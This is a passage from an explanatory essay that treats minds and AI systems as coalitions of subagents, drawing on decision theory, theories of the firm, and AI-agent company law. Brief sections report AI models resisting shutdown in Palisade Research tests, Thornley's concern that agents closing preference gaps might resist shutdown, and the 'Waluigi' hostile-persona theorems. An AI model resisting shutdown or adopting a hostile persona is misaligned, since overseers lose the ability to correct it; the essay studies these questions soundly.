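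A person who can't rank the toppings might not agree that the plan with no waivers is worse. If she starts with mushroom, waiving both vetoes gives her anchovy instead. If she starts with anchovy, it gives her pepperoni. She has no preference between the two toppings in either case, so keeping both vetoes never leaves her with something she likes less. But it gives her an even chance of mushroom or anchovy, instead of an even chance of anchovy or pepperoni. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that she is rationally required to prefer the better odds. The argument that a single person should complete her preferences depends on this principle. The argument for David and John doesn't, because they each have complete preferences and expect to gain from the waivers.

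### How much of the gap survives

In comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth replied that planning ahead just completes the preferences at the start, since once the agent has chosen a plan, it behaves as if it had ranked everything. Petersen answered with the example of a mule that can't compare hay and water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict what it will eat, but it hasn't come to prefer hay and might go for the water next time.

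I think the answer depends on how many choices the agent plans together.

If the agent faces the pizza situation twice and treats each time separately, it might have only John give up his veto the first time and only David the second, for totals of 4.5 for David and 3.5 for John. If both gave up their vetoes both times, the totals would be 5.0 for David and 4.0 for John, so an agent that planned the two rounds together would rule out the mixed plan. The plans that remain look like those of a single utility maximiser. For instance, an agent would give up both vetoes every time if it maximised a weighted sum of the two totals in which David's weight was between one third and two thirds. So incomplete preferences need not make an agent worse off, but the further ahead it plans, the fewer outward signs of them it will show.

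The gaps should be easiest to see in choices the agent didn't foresee. If these involve only options it already knew about, Petersen proves that all its gaps remain. If new options turn up, the rule can force its choice between options it can't rank, but only to a limited extent. Suppose the options fall into classes, such as accounting jobs and teaching jobs, and the agent can compare any two options within a class but none across classes. It can then always choose freely among at least as many options as there are classes. In this example, those options are the best accounting job and the best teaching job.

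David and John's full menu doesn't divide into separate classes, so the guarantee doesn't apply. They can compare anchovy with cheese and cheese with mushroom, but not anchovy with mushroom. Many real preferences are probably like this, since nearly everyone who can't rank two options can name a third that is worse than both.

Thornley is less confident than Petersen that the gaps will last. He accepts that agents following such policies act to some extent as if they were closing their gaps, and that facing a wide enough variety of choices might eventually make them behave as if their preferences were complete. He also points out that an agent has a reason to protect its preferences, since losing them would make it worse at getting what it now wants, but no similar reason to protect its gaps. The gaps matter to him because he wants to build AI systems that have no preference about when humans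 shut them down, and so won't spend resources on preventing shutdown. If such a system closed its gaps, it might start to resist being shut down.

### Different beliefs and changing values

The contract between David and John also assumes that they agree about which offers to expect. Suppose David thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that they will start with anchovy, while John thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that they will start with mushroom. Each now expects to be the one who usually gives way. If both gave up their vetoes, each would expect a 20 per cent chance of gaining 2 and an 80 per cent chance of losing 1, an average loss of 0.4. Changing the probabilities with which they waive their vetoes doesn't help, because each will sign only if the other's probability is more than twice his own, and that can't be true for both.

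Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might make the deal acceptable to both. John could promise David something worth one point to each of them if they start with anchovy, and David could promise John the same if they start with mushroom. Each thinks he will probably collect, and expects to gain 0.6 points from the bet, which turns his expected loss of 0.4 into a gain of 0.2. Both would then accept the deal, although they can't both be right about the odds.

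Values can also change. If a crowd of vegetarians is offering sausage pizza in exchange for mushroom, the pair might accept a mushroom pizza that neither wants to eat. That pizza becomes less valuable as the time left for trading runs out, or if they learn that most of the vegetarians have gone home. A contract that fixed their ranking of the toppings in advance would soon be out of date. Wentworth and Lorell think the contract should instead specify a policy for different circumstances. The parts of a person would have to agree on such a policy for a whole life, including circumstances that none of them has imagined.

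Some preference gaps are also worth keeping. Before a couple has a child, they may have no preference between the many children they might have. Once they have a daughter, they would refuse to exchange her for any of the others, no matter how much money they were offered. Their preferences depend on what has already happened, and they would fail the test for indifference. But few parents would want a contract that removed this attachment, and it would be odd to describe the attachment as a failure of two parts of them to reach a bargain.

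### Whether a market has a utility function

If members of a group can always gain by completing its preferences, markets ought to have representative agents. Wentworth and Lorell say that most economists today deny this for most real markets, and ask them, "why aren't you rich yet?" If a market's preferences are incomplete, some contract would make everyone in it better off, and whoever arranged the contract could take a share of the gains. If no such profit is available, a representative agent is a good model of the market.

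A third possibility is that the gains are real but smaller than the cost of collecting them. Wentworth and Lorell themselves expect most of the work to be designing the contracts and persuading ordinary people that they are worth signing. Investors also disagree about the future, and people who haven't been born yet can't sign contracts. A market could therefore lack a representative agent for a long time without anyone passing up an easy profit.

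Even where contracts succeed, the resulting utility function depends on more than the subagents' tastes and beliefs. Suppose Priya and Tom sign a contract that sets out how they will divide their wealth after every possible rise and fall in the share price, and no other contract would be better for both. If they share the same beliefs, they will then act like one investor who maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. But the weights depend on their bargaining positions when they signed, including how much money each of them had. Two markets containing people with the same tastes and beliefs could therefore have different utility functions because wealth was distributed differently when the people in them signed their contracts.

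### When every part gains by joining

The agents in Lee and colleagues' theory are sets of probabilities whose logarithms serve as utilities, unlike David and John, who each want particular pizzas. Lee and colleagues chose the logarithm because training usually rewards a language model for giving high log-probabilities to its training text. Many neural networks also end with a step that turns scores into probabilities. Adding scores before this step has the same effect as multiplying the probabilities afterwards, so multiplying, which Lee and colleagues call logarithmic pooling, is a natural way to combine the parts of such a network.

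A part's welfare is its expected utility, and its gain from joining a group is

gain = Σ P(o) log Pᵢ(o) − Σ Pᵢ(o) log Pᵢ(o)

Here P(o) is the probability the group assigns to outcome o, and Pᵢ(o) is the probability part i assigns to it. Part i gains if the group moves probability towards outcomes that part i already considers likely.

One can use this formula to see why two different parts can't both gain when there are only two outcomes. If a part gives one of the outcomes probability xᵢ and the group gives it x, the formula reduces to

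gain = (x − xᵢ) × log(xᵢ/(1 − xᵢ)).

The group's probability always lies between those of its two parts. Suppose both parts favour going out, one at 60 per cent and the other at 90 per cent. With equal weights, the group's probability is about 79 per cent. The less enthusiastic part gains 0.08 because the group is more likely to go out than that part would be alone, while the other part loses 0.25. If the parts favour opposite outcomes, each part's preferred outcome is less likely than if that part decided alone, so both lose.

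With a third outcome, the parts have something to agree on. In an example based on Lee and colleagues' general construction, two parts of the woman plan her Sunday.

| | Visit her sister | Work | Sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 89.9% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Sleeper | 89.9% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Both, after multiplying | 97.8% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Each part almost rules out the other's second choice, so the group's probability moves to the visit, which both like best. Each part's expected utility rises from −0.33 to −0.20. Multiplying is like the veto rule in that if any part gave an outcome zero probability, the group would too. Averaging can't benefit every part because it spreads the group's probability more widely than the parts spread theirs on average.

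The gain is real by this definition, but it depends on how the parts behave alone. The planner alone is assumed to choose at random according to its probabilities, so about one Sunday in ten it doesn't get its favourite. If it chose its favourite every time, its utility would be −0.11, which is better than the group can offer. So the theorem gives conditions under which agents that act at random can benefit from joining. It doesn't give an expected utility maximiser any reason to join, because a maximiser with a free choice would already visit her sister every Sunday.

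The theory also can't be used to count the parts. Lee and colleagues prove that if an agent gives every outcome a nonzero probability, one can split it into any number of different parts that multiply back to the original. One chooses every part except the last more or less freely, then sets the last so that the product matches the original. A modeller could divide the woman into two subagents or two hundred this way. Requiring every part to gain rules out some divisions, such as those into slightly altered copies of the whole, but it doesn't single out one as correct.

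### Helpful and hostile personas

Lee and colleagues apply their theory to the "Waluigi effect", named after the villainous counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's Mario games. Users of language models have reported that training a model to be helpful can make it easier to bring out a hostile persona. In the theory, "Luigi" is a part that favours helpful responses and "Waluigi" is a part that works against them. Lee and colleagues prove that if Luigi gains weight while the model's overall behaviour stays almost the same, either another helpful part must lose weight or a hostile one must gain some.

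Suppose each unit of weight on Luigi pushes the model one unit towards helpfulness, each unit on Waluigi pushes it one unit back, and a neutral part has no effect. A trainer raises Luigi's weight by 0.10 but allows the model's behaviour to shift by at most 0.02. Waluigi's weight must then rise by at least 0.08, and the neutral part's weight must fall by at least 0.18 to keep the total at one. If there were a second helpful part, the trainer could reduce its weight by 0.08 and keep Waluigi's weight unchanged.

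Much of this follows from the assumption that the model barely changes. Trainers often limit how much a model's behaviour can change, so that it doesn't lose other abilities. But training for helpfulness is usually meant to change the model's behaviour. If the trainer allowed a shift of 0.10 in this example, Waluigi wouldn't need to gain any weight.

A second theorem concerns how to make a harmful outcome less likely with only a small change. A trainer who can adjust only the existing parts may have no good way to target the harm. Bringing out the hostile persona first gives the trainer one more thing to adjust, so pushing against it can reduce the probability of harm more for a change of the same size. Lee and colleagues conclude that bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it works better than strengthening Luigi alone. This holds only approximately, for small changes, and only if the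 persona adds something that the existing adjustments didn't already cover. The comparison also leaves out the harm from bringing out the hostile persona, which might be considerable if the suppression failed.

Lee and colleagues present these results about probabilities as a theoretical baseline. They use "Luigi" and "Waluigi" as convenient names for directions in which the probabilities can move, and the theorems can hold even if those directions don't match anything a researcher could recognise or locate inside a trained model. To test the theorems, someone would have to find such components in a real model, strengthen the helpful one, and measure whether a hostile one grew by the predicted amount.

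## Treating a cluster of subagents as a firm

Economists argue about whether a market has a utility function, but they routinely assume that a firm has one. In the usual textbook model, a firm picks whichever plan makes the most profit, whatever its employees would prefer. Economists also have theories of where a firm ends, which explain why a bakery employs its bakers but buys its flour. But a company can have a clear boundary while its managers fight over every decision. Likewise, explaining why some subagents in a mind belong together doesn't show that they act as one agent.

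### The firm as a single maximiser

In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) call the textbook firm a "black box" that maximises profit or, more accurately, present value (what future payments are worth today). They complain that economists had taken only a few tentative steps towards a theory of how people with conflicting aims produce that result.

For the owners, at least, the standard answer is the Fisher separation theorem, named after the economist Irving Fisher. Suppose Maya and Joe each own half of a firm that can pay out £100 now or £120 in a year, and banks lend and take deposits at 10 per cent. The £120 is worth 120/1.10, or £109.09, today. Joe wants to spend his share now, but he still does better if the firm waits, because he can borrow £54.55 today and repay it with his £60 next year. If the firm paid out now, he would get only £50. Maya is saving for her retirement,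 and she also does better if the firm waits, because £50 deposited now would grow to only £55 by next year. Both therefore vote to wait, and an outsider can predict the firm's choice from the interest rate alone.

This works only if the owners can trade freely. If Joe's bank charges him 25 per cent, £60 next year is worth only £48 to him today, and he votes for the £100. If the firm is choosing between umbrellas and ice cream, the owners must also be able to trade money in a wet summer for money in a dry one. Economists call markets complete when every such claim has a price. The firm must be too small to change those prices, and its owners must care about it only as a source of money. If Joe lives next door to the factory, he may prefer a quieter plan that pays less.

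### What subagents could use as money

Maya and Joe can agree because each can spend money on what they want and keep the other from taking it. The planner and the sleeper have no obvious equivalent of money.

Money can partly align a person's subagents, because each can use it to get what it wants. A taxi buys the sleeper twenty more minutes in bed, and a cleaner gives the planner a free evening, so both should want the woman to take whichever pay offer is worth most. But people sometimes choose differently. Someone who follows Ainslie's formula with k = 0.2 per day takes £50 now over £100 in ten days. If she could borrow £50 at 10 per cent a year, she could spend it today, wait for the £100, and repay £50.14. If she had this option and still took the £50, she would miss a deal that suited both her patient and her impatient parts, and anyone who treated her as a profit-maximiser would predict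 her choice wrongly.

Free time is another candidate, since the planner and the sleeper both want more of it. If working from home saves two hours of travel, both should favour it, much as both owners favour the larger sum. But the sleeper values an hour at six in the morning more than an hour at noon, and there is no market rate for trading one for the other. The planner might oppose working from home if it expected the sleeper to take both hours. The influence that parts bid in auction models is a third candidate, but nobody can measure it yet.

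If nothing serves as money, there may be no single most valuable plan. Suppose one plan for Saturday gives the planner 8 and the sleeper 2, and another gives the planner 4 and the sleeper 5. If they could pay each other in these units, the first plan would be worth 10 and the second 9. The planner could choose the first and give the sleeper 3.5, leaving the planner with 4.5 and the sleeper with 5.5, so both would do better than under the second plan. If they can't pay each other, the planner prefers the first plan and the sleeper prefers the second. A contract between them could still make the woman act like a single maximiser, but an outsider couldn't look up the weights it gives the planner and the sleeper as he could look up an interest rate.

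### Why a firm is not a person

Even when a firm's owners agree, someone else often runs it. A manager who owns the whole firm pays the full £1,000 for a grander office. If he sells 60 per cent to outsiders, the office costs him only £400, so he will buy it even if it is worth only £500 to him. Jensen and Meckling call the costs of such conflicts agency costs. They include what the owners spend to monitor and restrain the manager, what the manager spends to reassure them, and the losses that remain because preventing them all would cost too much.

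The woman has similar costs. She moves the clock across the room to restrain the sleeper, and the remaining loss is the mornings when she stays in bed anyway. Jensen and Meckling point out that some loss is compatible with efficiency. If she oversleeps one day in ten, preventing it might be more trouble than the lost hour is worth.

Jensen and Meckling warn that "the firm is not an individual". They see it as a legal fiction that ties together many contracts, and its behaviour as the outcome of a complicated process, like a market's. People seldom talk about the wheat market as if it were a person with intentions, but they often make this mistake with companies. Jensen and Meckling therefore think it is seriously misleading to ask whether a firm has a social responsibility.

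The warning is compatible with the intentional stance, since a rival can predict that a firm will cut its prices without thinking the firm has a mind. The warning matters more when someone wants to know whom to blame, or what would change under a different manager. Jensen and Meckling assume that each individual is a maximiser, but if people have parts with conflicting aims, the warning applies to them too. Asking what the woman "really" wants at six in the morning may then be as unhelpful as asking what the wheat market wants.

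Jensen and Meckling also say that it makes little sense to separate what is inside a firm from what is outside it, because a firm has contracts with its customers and suppliers as well as with its staff. Other economists think the difference between hiring someone and buying from them is exactly what a theory of the firm should explain.

### Coase and the cost of bargaining

Economists in the 1930s often described the economy as running itself through prices, with workers moving into trades that pay better. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, noticed that inside a company, a workman changes departments "because he is ordered to do so". It is puzzling that companies use orders if prices coordinate people so well.

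Coase doubts that firms exist because people like taking or giving orders. If workers liked taking orders, they would accept lower pay to work for someone else, but most people seem to prefer being their own master. If bosses liked giving orders, they would pay to do it, but most of them earn money by it.

His own answer is that using prices has a cost, because someone has to find out what the prices are and negotiate each exchange. These costs are now called transaction costs. An employee signs one contract instead of many and agrees to follow the employer's directions within certain limits. This suits work that is hard to specify in advance. A café can order next month's milk today, but it employs its manager because it can't list everything the manager will have to deal with. A firm grows by taking over exchanges that cost less to direct internally than to make on the market.

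A firm's boundary can move even if the work stays the same. In Coase's example, a sales tax applies when one firm buys from another but not when one department supplies another, so it encourages firms to grow.

To apply this to subagents, suppose that two of them have to make some decisions together. Bargaining over each decision costs 3, perhaps in minutes of dithering. They could instead merge under a single authority, which costs 12 a day to maintain and 1 for each decision. If they make n joint decisions a day, merging is cheaper when

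12 + n < 3n,

which is when n is greater than six.

The planner and the sleeper make about two joint decisions a day, one at bedtime and one when the alarm rings. These cost them 6 if they stay separate and 14 if they merge, so they should stay separate. If the woman has a baby who wakes her eight times a night, they face ten decisions, which cost 30 if they stay separate and 22 if they merge, so a single authority should take over her nights. Nobody has measured these costs in a real person, though one could start by timing how long a person hesitates over choices on which the planner and the sleeper disagree.

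One of Ainslie's personal rules, such as always getting up at six, also replaces many bargains with one. But the rule settles the details in advance, while Coase's contract leaves them to whoever gives the orders. Under a contract like Coase's, the woman could stay in bed with flu without breaking it.

Whether merging is worthwhile also depends on the number of subagents. *The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) points out that if every pair of parts needs its own arrangement, costs grow roughly with the square of the number of parts. Four subagents form six pairs, and ten form 45. If each pair makes one decision a day at the costs above, and the authority still costs 12, four subagents break even by merging and five save 8 a day. But if the parts share a standard, each needs only one link to it, so ten subagents need ten links and have less reason to merge.

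Klein and Wieczorek think AI agents could produce this second pattern among companies, favouring smaller firms, but only if checking the agents' work stays cheap as more agents take part in each task. The pair founded a company that builds infrastructure for such agents.

### Teams, hold-up and control

Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz focused on team production and rejected the idea that authority defines a firm. In team production, people make something together and it is hard to tell who contributed what. Suppose two people are pushing a stalled car. Extra effort from either gives the pair a benefit of 10 but takes 6 from the person making it. If they share the benefit equally, each would gain 5 and lose 6 by trying harder, so neither does, and together they miss a net gain of 8. Dessein's *Incomplete Contracts and Firm Boundaries* describes their solution as a specialist who monitors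 the team and rewards each member for what they put in. The monitor keeps the remaining profit and so has a reason to watch closely.

On this theory, subagents should fuse when nobody can separate their contributions. A good speech may depend on a memory for jokes and a fear of boring people, and it would be hard to say how much each contributed. But a monitor that could work this out might be as complicated as the person, which would bring back the infinite regress. Jensen and Meckling also think the theory is too narrow, since firms have to monitor suppliers and lenders with whom they produce nothing jointly.

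Oliver Williamson's theory concerns investments that are worth much more in one relationship than anywhere else. Suppose a supplier pays £60 for a mould that makes a part only one carmaker can use, and the part is worth £100 to the carmaker. The carmaker can then refuse to buy unless the price is low. If they split the £100 equally, the supplier gets £50 and loses £10 overall. A supplier who expects this won't buy the mould, and the two miss a joint gain of £40. Economists call this problem hold-up, and the carmaker could avoid it by owning the supplier.

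Something similar can happen when the planner spends three months revising for an exam. The revision is wasted if the woman sleeps through the exam, so the sleeper could demand a great deal the night before. Williamson's theory predicts that subagents will fuse when one makes a large investment that pays off only with the other's help. If they can't fuse, the woman may never sign up for the exam, because she doesn't trust herself to turn up.

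Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore explain why merging can also do harm. Contracts can't cover everything, so someone needs residual control rights, which are the rights to decide whatever a contract leaves open. On their theory, these rights belong to whoever owns the assets, and a firm is a set of assets with one owner. Owning an asset strengthens the owner's bargaining position, which gives the owner more reason to make efforts that a contract can't require, but gives everyone else less reason to do so.

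Suppose the asset is the woman's Sunday. The planner can prepare for it at a cost of 30 and make the day worth 50 more, while the sleeper can prepare at a cost of 10 and make it worth 16 more. Whichever of them controls Sunday keeps the full benefit of its own preparation. The other has to bargain for its benefit and gets half. If the planner controls Sunday, it prepares but the sleeper doesn't, because the sleeper would spend 10 to gain 8. The net gain is 20. If the sleeper controls Sunday, only the sleeper prepares, and the net gain is 6. The planner should therefore have control. But if the planner's preparation matters only in the morning and the sleeper's only in the afternoon, each could control half the day. Both would then prepare, for a net gain of 26, so they should stay separate.

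Dessein notes that this theory contains no management, only a buyer and a seller who trade. He proposes models in which managers give orders. An independent supplier pays its own costs, so it works hard to reduce them but resists requests that would raise them. An employee has little stake in those costs, so he works less hard to reduce them but is more willing to follow instructions.

In the simplest version of Dessein's model, with no bonuses, independent effort is worth v²/2, where v is how much each unit of effort saves. Management is worth p/2, where p is the chance that a given adjustment would help the rest of the firm, so merging is better when p is greater than v². If v is 0.6 and p is 0.5, merging is worth 0.25 and staying separate is worth 0.18. This suggests that subagents should merge when they constantly have to adjust to each other, and stay separate when they mostly need to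 work hard on their own.

The four boundary theories don't always agree. The table applies them to the planner and the sleeper, and to two subagents of a novelist, a drafter that produces pages and an editor that improves them.

| Theory | Planner and sleeper | Drafter and editor |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction costs (Coase) | Separate, because they make few joint decisions | Fused, because every page needs many |
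| Team production (Alchian and Demsetz) | Separate, because it is easy to tell work from sleep | Fused, because nobody can say which one made a sentence good |
| Hold-up (Williamson) | Separate on most days, with pressure to fuse before an exam | Fused, because the draft is worth little until the editor helps |
| Residual control rights (Grossman, Hart and Moore) | One controls any time they can't divide, if its effort matters much more | Separate, if both must make efforts that nobody can demand |

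### Boundaries based on cost or similarity

A bakery may employ an accountant who has little in common with its bakers, while an almost identical bakery across the road is a separate firm. Clustering people by similarity would group the bakers from both firms together and leave out the accountant.

Clustering by agreement and Coase's rule can give opposite answers about which subagents to join. In the woman's diary of twenty choices, her wish for promotion disagreed with her wish to please her boss on two and with her wish for sleep on fourteen. Suppose she makes all twenty choices in one day, and bargaining costs 3 only when two wishes disagree. Merging either pair costs 32. Keeping promotion separate from pleasing her boss costs 6, while keeping it separate from sleep costs 42. Coase's rule therefore joins promotion with sleep, although clustering by agreement would join it with pleasing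 her boss.

Wishes that agree can act together without an authority, so merging them saves little. Merging wishes that often conflict saves more, though the authority might also cost more to run. If the authority cost more than 22 a day instead of 12, the wishes for promotion and sleep would stay separate as well.

Coase's approach has more in common with clustering by strength of interaction, because parts that affect each other a lot usually have many joint decisions to make. But it also counts the cost of merging, which explains why a divorcing couple who argue all day shouldn't form one household. It needs no resolution setting because the costs determine the boundary, but those costs are hard to measure. Two wishes merged under one authority may also fail to act as one agent, because the authority may not be able to control them, just as owners may fail to control a manager.

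### Where the comparison breaks down

Workers can usually resign, which limits what an employer can do to them. Coase assumes a similar freedom when he says people can return to the market if an employer can't offer a better deal. The sleeper can't leave the woman and join someone else, so a merger could make it permanently worse off and still last. In a footnote, Coase says a contract with no limits on the employer's power would amount to voluntary slavery, which may be closer to a subagent's position than a job is. A defender of the comparison can reply that subagents may be able to strike. One part of Eric did something like this when it exhausted him until he stopped doing what he had promised.

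Subagents also have no property that a court would protect. In Grossman, Hart and Moore's theory, an owner can rely on keeping a machine even when someone else wants it. The sleeper controls the woman's hand at six in the morning, but might lose that control if her routine changed. However, many business partners keep promises that no court would enforce because they expect to deal with each other again. The planner and the sleeper meet every night, so they may have the same reason to keep theirs. The woman can also get outside help, such as by paying for an early class in advance. The theory may therefore still apply where control is stable, as it seems to be if the sleeper has won every morning for years.

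Subagents also have few outside prices to compare. The planner can't judge whether it is getting a fair deal on an hour of wakefulness, because there is no rival sleeper to give it a quote. Competition also puts some badly organised firms out of business, but a badly organised mind can carry on for decades, which removes one of the main reasons to expect its boundaries to be efficient. People do face some outside prices, such as those of taxis and coffee, and they may learn to drop routines that exhaust them. However, learning can also produce arrangements as bad as Eric's.

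Perhaps the most serious difference is that a person can change what her parts want. After a year of early starts, the sleeper may want less sleep. One could say that merging reduced the losses from conflict, but it would be hard to say whether the sleeper gained, because the answer depends on whether we judge by its old preferences or its new ones. Companies also train their staff and try to make them loyal, so an economist could treat these changes as an investment. That might help predict when a mind will reshape a part, but it wouldn't show whether the part is better off.

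These differences most weaken the case for owners' agreement, which depends on market prices and enforceable shares. Coase's rule can still apply without either, provided that evolution or learning tends to favour arrangements that use fewer resources.

### Managers and markets among AI models

People who organise groups of AI models face some of the same choices. A 2026 scheme defines a "macroagent" as any process that optimises for something and has agents among its parts, such as a company, a market or a team of AI models. It describes a macroagent by the information its members share, the rules they work under, and the members themselves. For a carmaker, these might be its designs and accounts, its budgets and reporting lines, and its staff.

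Under this scheme, most macroagents are not agents themselves, which fits Jensen and Meckling's warning, though a very coherent one might be. The scheme also helps explain how a company can pursue profit in ways that few of its employees would choose, since its behaviour depends on rules and incentives as well as on its members' values. But the scheme has no rule for where one macroagent ends and the next begins.

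*Why Coase Needs Hayek* (Krishnan, 2026) compared three ways of using AI models on 15 tasks. In the first, a strong model worked alone. In the second, a managing model divided each task among three workers, criticised their answers and revised the result. The third was a market in which three models bid for each task, and the system judged the winning model's answer and updated that model's reputation. The market averaged 7.2 out of 10 and cost $1.34 in total. The model working alone also averaged 7.2 but cost $1.69, while the managed group averaged 6.7 and cost $5.33.

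The model working alone did best on most of the coding tasks, where it helped to keep the whole program in view. The manager helped most with a coding task that divided neatly into parts. The market clearly did best on reasoning, partly because another model could try after the first one failed. Only the market runs solved the hardest problem.

Readers of Krishnan's blog, Strange Loop Canon, raised a strong objection to treating this result as evidence that coordinating by orders can be less efficient than coordinating by prices. His diagram showed a judge and a chance to retry only in the market, and either could have helped the other two arrangements. The readers also doubted that it was a market, since the models had no money they valued. Krishnan replied that the purpose was to find a good way for models to organise themselves. With so few tasks and this difference between the arrangements,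 the experiment is better evidence of the value of a second attempt than of where a firm's boundary should be.

### A company form for AI agents

Subagents in a mind have no enforceable property and no outside market, but a law could give AI agents both. Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib propose such a law in *How to Count AIs*. It would create the A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run, so a court could take the company's assets if its AIs caused harm.

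They distinguish two kinds of identity that the law needs to establish. "Thin" identity connects an AI's action to a responsible human. "Thick" identity picks out which AIs share a set of goals, so that a penalty affects the right ones. To explain thick identity, they imagine twins, Anna and Betty. If each cares only about herself, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both are happy whenever either gets what she wants, Anna might confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can carry on, so the law has to punish them together.

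AIs can raise both problems, because some may care about their copies and others may not. In tests by Palisade Research that the paper cites, models that already resisted shutdown did so more when told they were the only copy. Pearson (2026), in *One AI, two AI, red AI, blue AI*, complicates this further with an imaginary assistant called Spot. Its owner copies it for her sister and later moves the original to a new model. The sister's copy still runs on the old model but has only some of Spot's memories and a changed personality, so no fact about either assistant determines which one is Spot.

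With A-corps, the law would count companies instead, which avoids this puzzle. The AI that runs an A-corp would hold a secure digital key to it and could issue limited permissions to others. For example, it might allow one AI to spend up to $100 and another only to look at network settings. An AI booking a flight to Istanbul could let another AI that preferred Copenhagen find a taxi to the airport, without letting it choose the destination. Since the hired AI couldn't own money, the A-corp might compensate it by letting it use some of the company's resources for its own goals.

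The boundary of an A-corp would therefore often be closer to Coase's than to that of a cluster of similar goals. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect the AIs in charge to share goals, while those with narrow permissions might have quite different ones. They also expect A-corps whose managers work against each other to run out of money, so that coherent ones remain. This may not work completely, because, as Jensen and Meckling showed for ordinary companies, investors may keep funding a firm whose manager doesn't maximise its value if stopping him would cost more than it saved.

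Argentina's government has tried something similar. In May 2026 it sent Congress a bill to create "Automated Companies" run by AI agents, according to *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). The draft still required a human in charge, according to *Milei Wants Argentina to Be the First Home for AI-Run Firms* (Lopez, 2026). It was still a bill in late September, when *Milei busca presentar a Argentina como un “campo de experimentación”* (Culshaw, 2026) reported that technology analysts had called it a leap into the void.

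The bill would make such a company pay for harm caused by its AIs, but Arbel, Goldstein and Salib point out that it includes no digital keys or public registry. So a victim might not be able to find out which company's AI was responsible.

Shruti Rajagopalan doubts that legal personhood is the right solution, arguing in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) that it is neither necessary nor sufficient. The law has long treated nonhuman things such as corporations, Hindu idols and rivers as persons, but they have always acted through humans whom officials could find, question, prosecute and replace. An A-corp would have human owners, but the AIs would make the decisions. Its owners might be unable to explain those decisions in court, so the law would have to rely much more on the threat of taking the company's assets.

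## Economic models of the brain as an organisation

A firm's owner who can't watch her manager all day can change what he gains from each choice or limit his choices. Economists have built models in which one part of a person controls another in these two ways. The models predict how much the person will save, spend and work, so they go further than comparing a mind to a firm.

### A planner and many doers

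Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin's *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1981) divides a person into a far-sighted planner and a series of short-sighted doers. Shefrin (2025) calls it the first formal economic model with two systems in one decision-maker. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) discussed it when Thaler won the Nobel prize in economics.

In an earlier draft, Shefrin and Thaler (1978) give the person a new doer in each period. Doer t controls that period's consumption, cₜ, and cares only about its own satisfaction, Zₜ, which rises with cₜ. The planner consumes nothing. It ranks whole lives by a utility function

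V(Z₁, Z₂, …, Z_T), where c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T can't exceed lifetime income.

If nothing restrained the first doer, it would borrow against all future income and spend the lot.

The planner can restrain a doer in two ways. It can make spending less enjoyable, for example through guilt, until the doer chooses to stop. Or it can impose a rule that limits what the doer can spend. But guilt also spoils the spending that still takes place.

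Suppose a woman has £125 for a two-day trip, and spending c pounds in a day gives that day's doer √c units of pleasure. Without restraint, the first doer spends everything and gets 11.2 units, and the second gets nothing. If the planner can use only guilt, it gets the highest total by taking away 0.1 units for every pound spent on the first day. The first doer then stops at £25, and guilt reduces its pleasure from 5 units to 2.5. The second spends the remaining £100 and gets 10, for a total of 12.5. But if the woman locks half the money in the hotel safe on the first day, each doer spends £62.50 and the total is 15.8.

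Rules aren't always better, because someone has to enforce them and they can't allow for every good exception. Shefrin and Thaler compare the planner to the owner of a bank. When the owner handles loans herself, she uses a scoring formula and interviews the applicants. An employee might interview just as well but have less reason to take care, since he doesn't keep the profits. The owner may therefore tell him to follow the formula, or let him use his judgement only in borderline cases. People do something similar when they make it a rule to borrow only for a house or a car.

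Shefrin and Thaler support the model with examples of people limiting their own options. Many Americans saved in Christmas clubs, which for years paid no interest, when they could have used an ordinary savings account. Students turned down loans at 3 per cent that they could have put in the bank at a profit. Some college basketball players who had signed professional contracts asked for a $10,000 bonus payable when they graduated. These cases are hard to explain if people always carry out their plans, but they are anecdotes, and the students may have disliked the paperwork.

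Shefrin and Thaler also side with the planner in their model. They describe a man who at three in the afternoon wants fish for dinner, but at dinner time always wants meat. If he shops at three, he has no reason to buy fish unless he thinks his earlier preference is the better one. They use this example to criticise the economist Robert Strotz, who had explained commitments by changes in taste alone. His model, in their words, has doers but no planner. Adding a planner explains why someone regrets her lapses, but doesn't show that she is right to regret them.

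*Unfinished business*, a later paper on the model, acknowledges that the 1981 version left out temptation and mental accounting, the habit of treating money differently depending on which pot it is in. The model also simplifies by assuming that the planner knows exactly how much each doer wants things.

### A planner that doesn't know what the doer wants

Brocas and Carrillo (2008) drop that assumption in *The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization*. They consider three sources of conflict between brain systems: one system has information the other lacks, one looks further ahead, and one may overvalue what is immediately available.

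Slides for an early version, by Brocas and Carrillo (2005), set out the case with the first two conflicts. There are two dates. On date t, the person consumes cₜ and does an amount of work nₜ, up to some maximum. The doer on that date wants to maximise

θₜu(cₜ) − nₜ

where u rises with consumption, but ever more slowly, and θₜ is how strongly the doer wants to consume that day. The planner cares about both dates equally and wants to maximise

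θ₁u(c₁) − n₁ + θ₂u(c₂) − n₂.

Each unit of work pays for one unit of consumption, and savings earn interest at rate r, so

(1 + r)c₁ + c₂ ≤ (1 + r)n₁ + n₂.

Only the doer knows θₜ. The planner knows how likely each value is and can impose any rule that doesn't depend on θₜ itself. The doer can't resign, so the planner needn't offer it a minimum level of satisfaction.

On the second date, the planner and the doer have nothing to disagree about, because the first date is over and both care only about what is left. The planner lets the doer choose, and under the budget constraint the doer has to work to pay for anything its savings don't cover.

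On the first date, the planner and the doer disagree about both work and consumption. If the planner knew θ₁, it would make the doer work as much as possible, because earnings from the first date collect interest, and it would allow more consumption when θ₁ was high. Work and consumption on that date would then be unrelated. But the planner can't learn θ₁ by asking, because the doer doesn't care about the second date and would always claim to want a lot.

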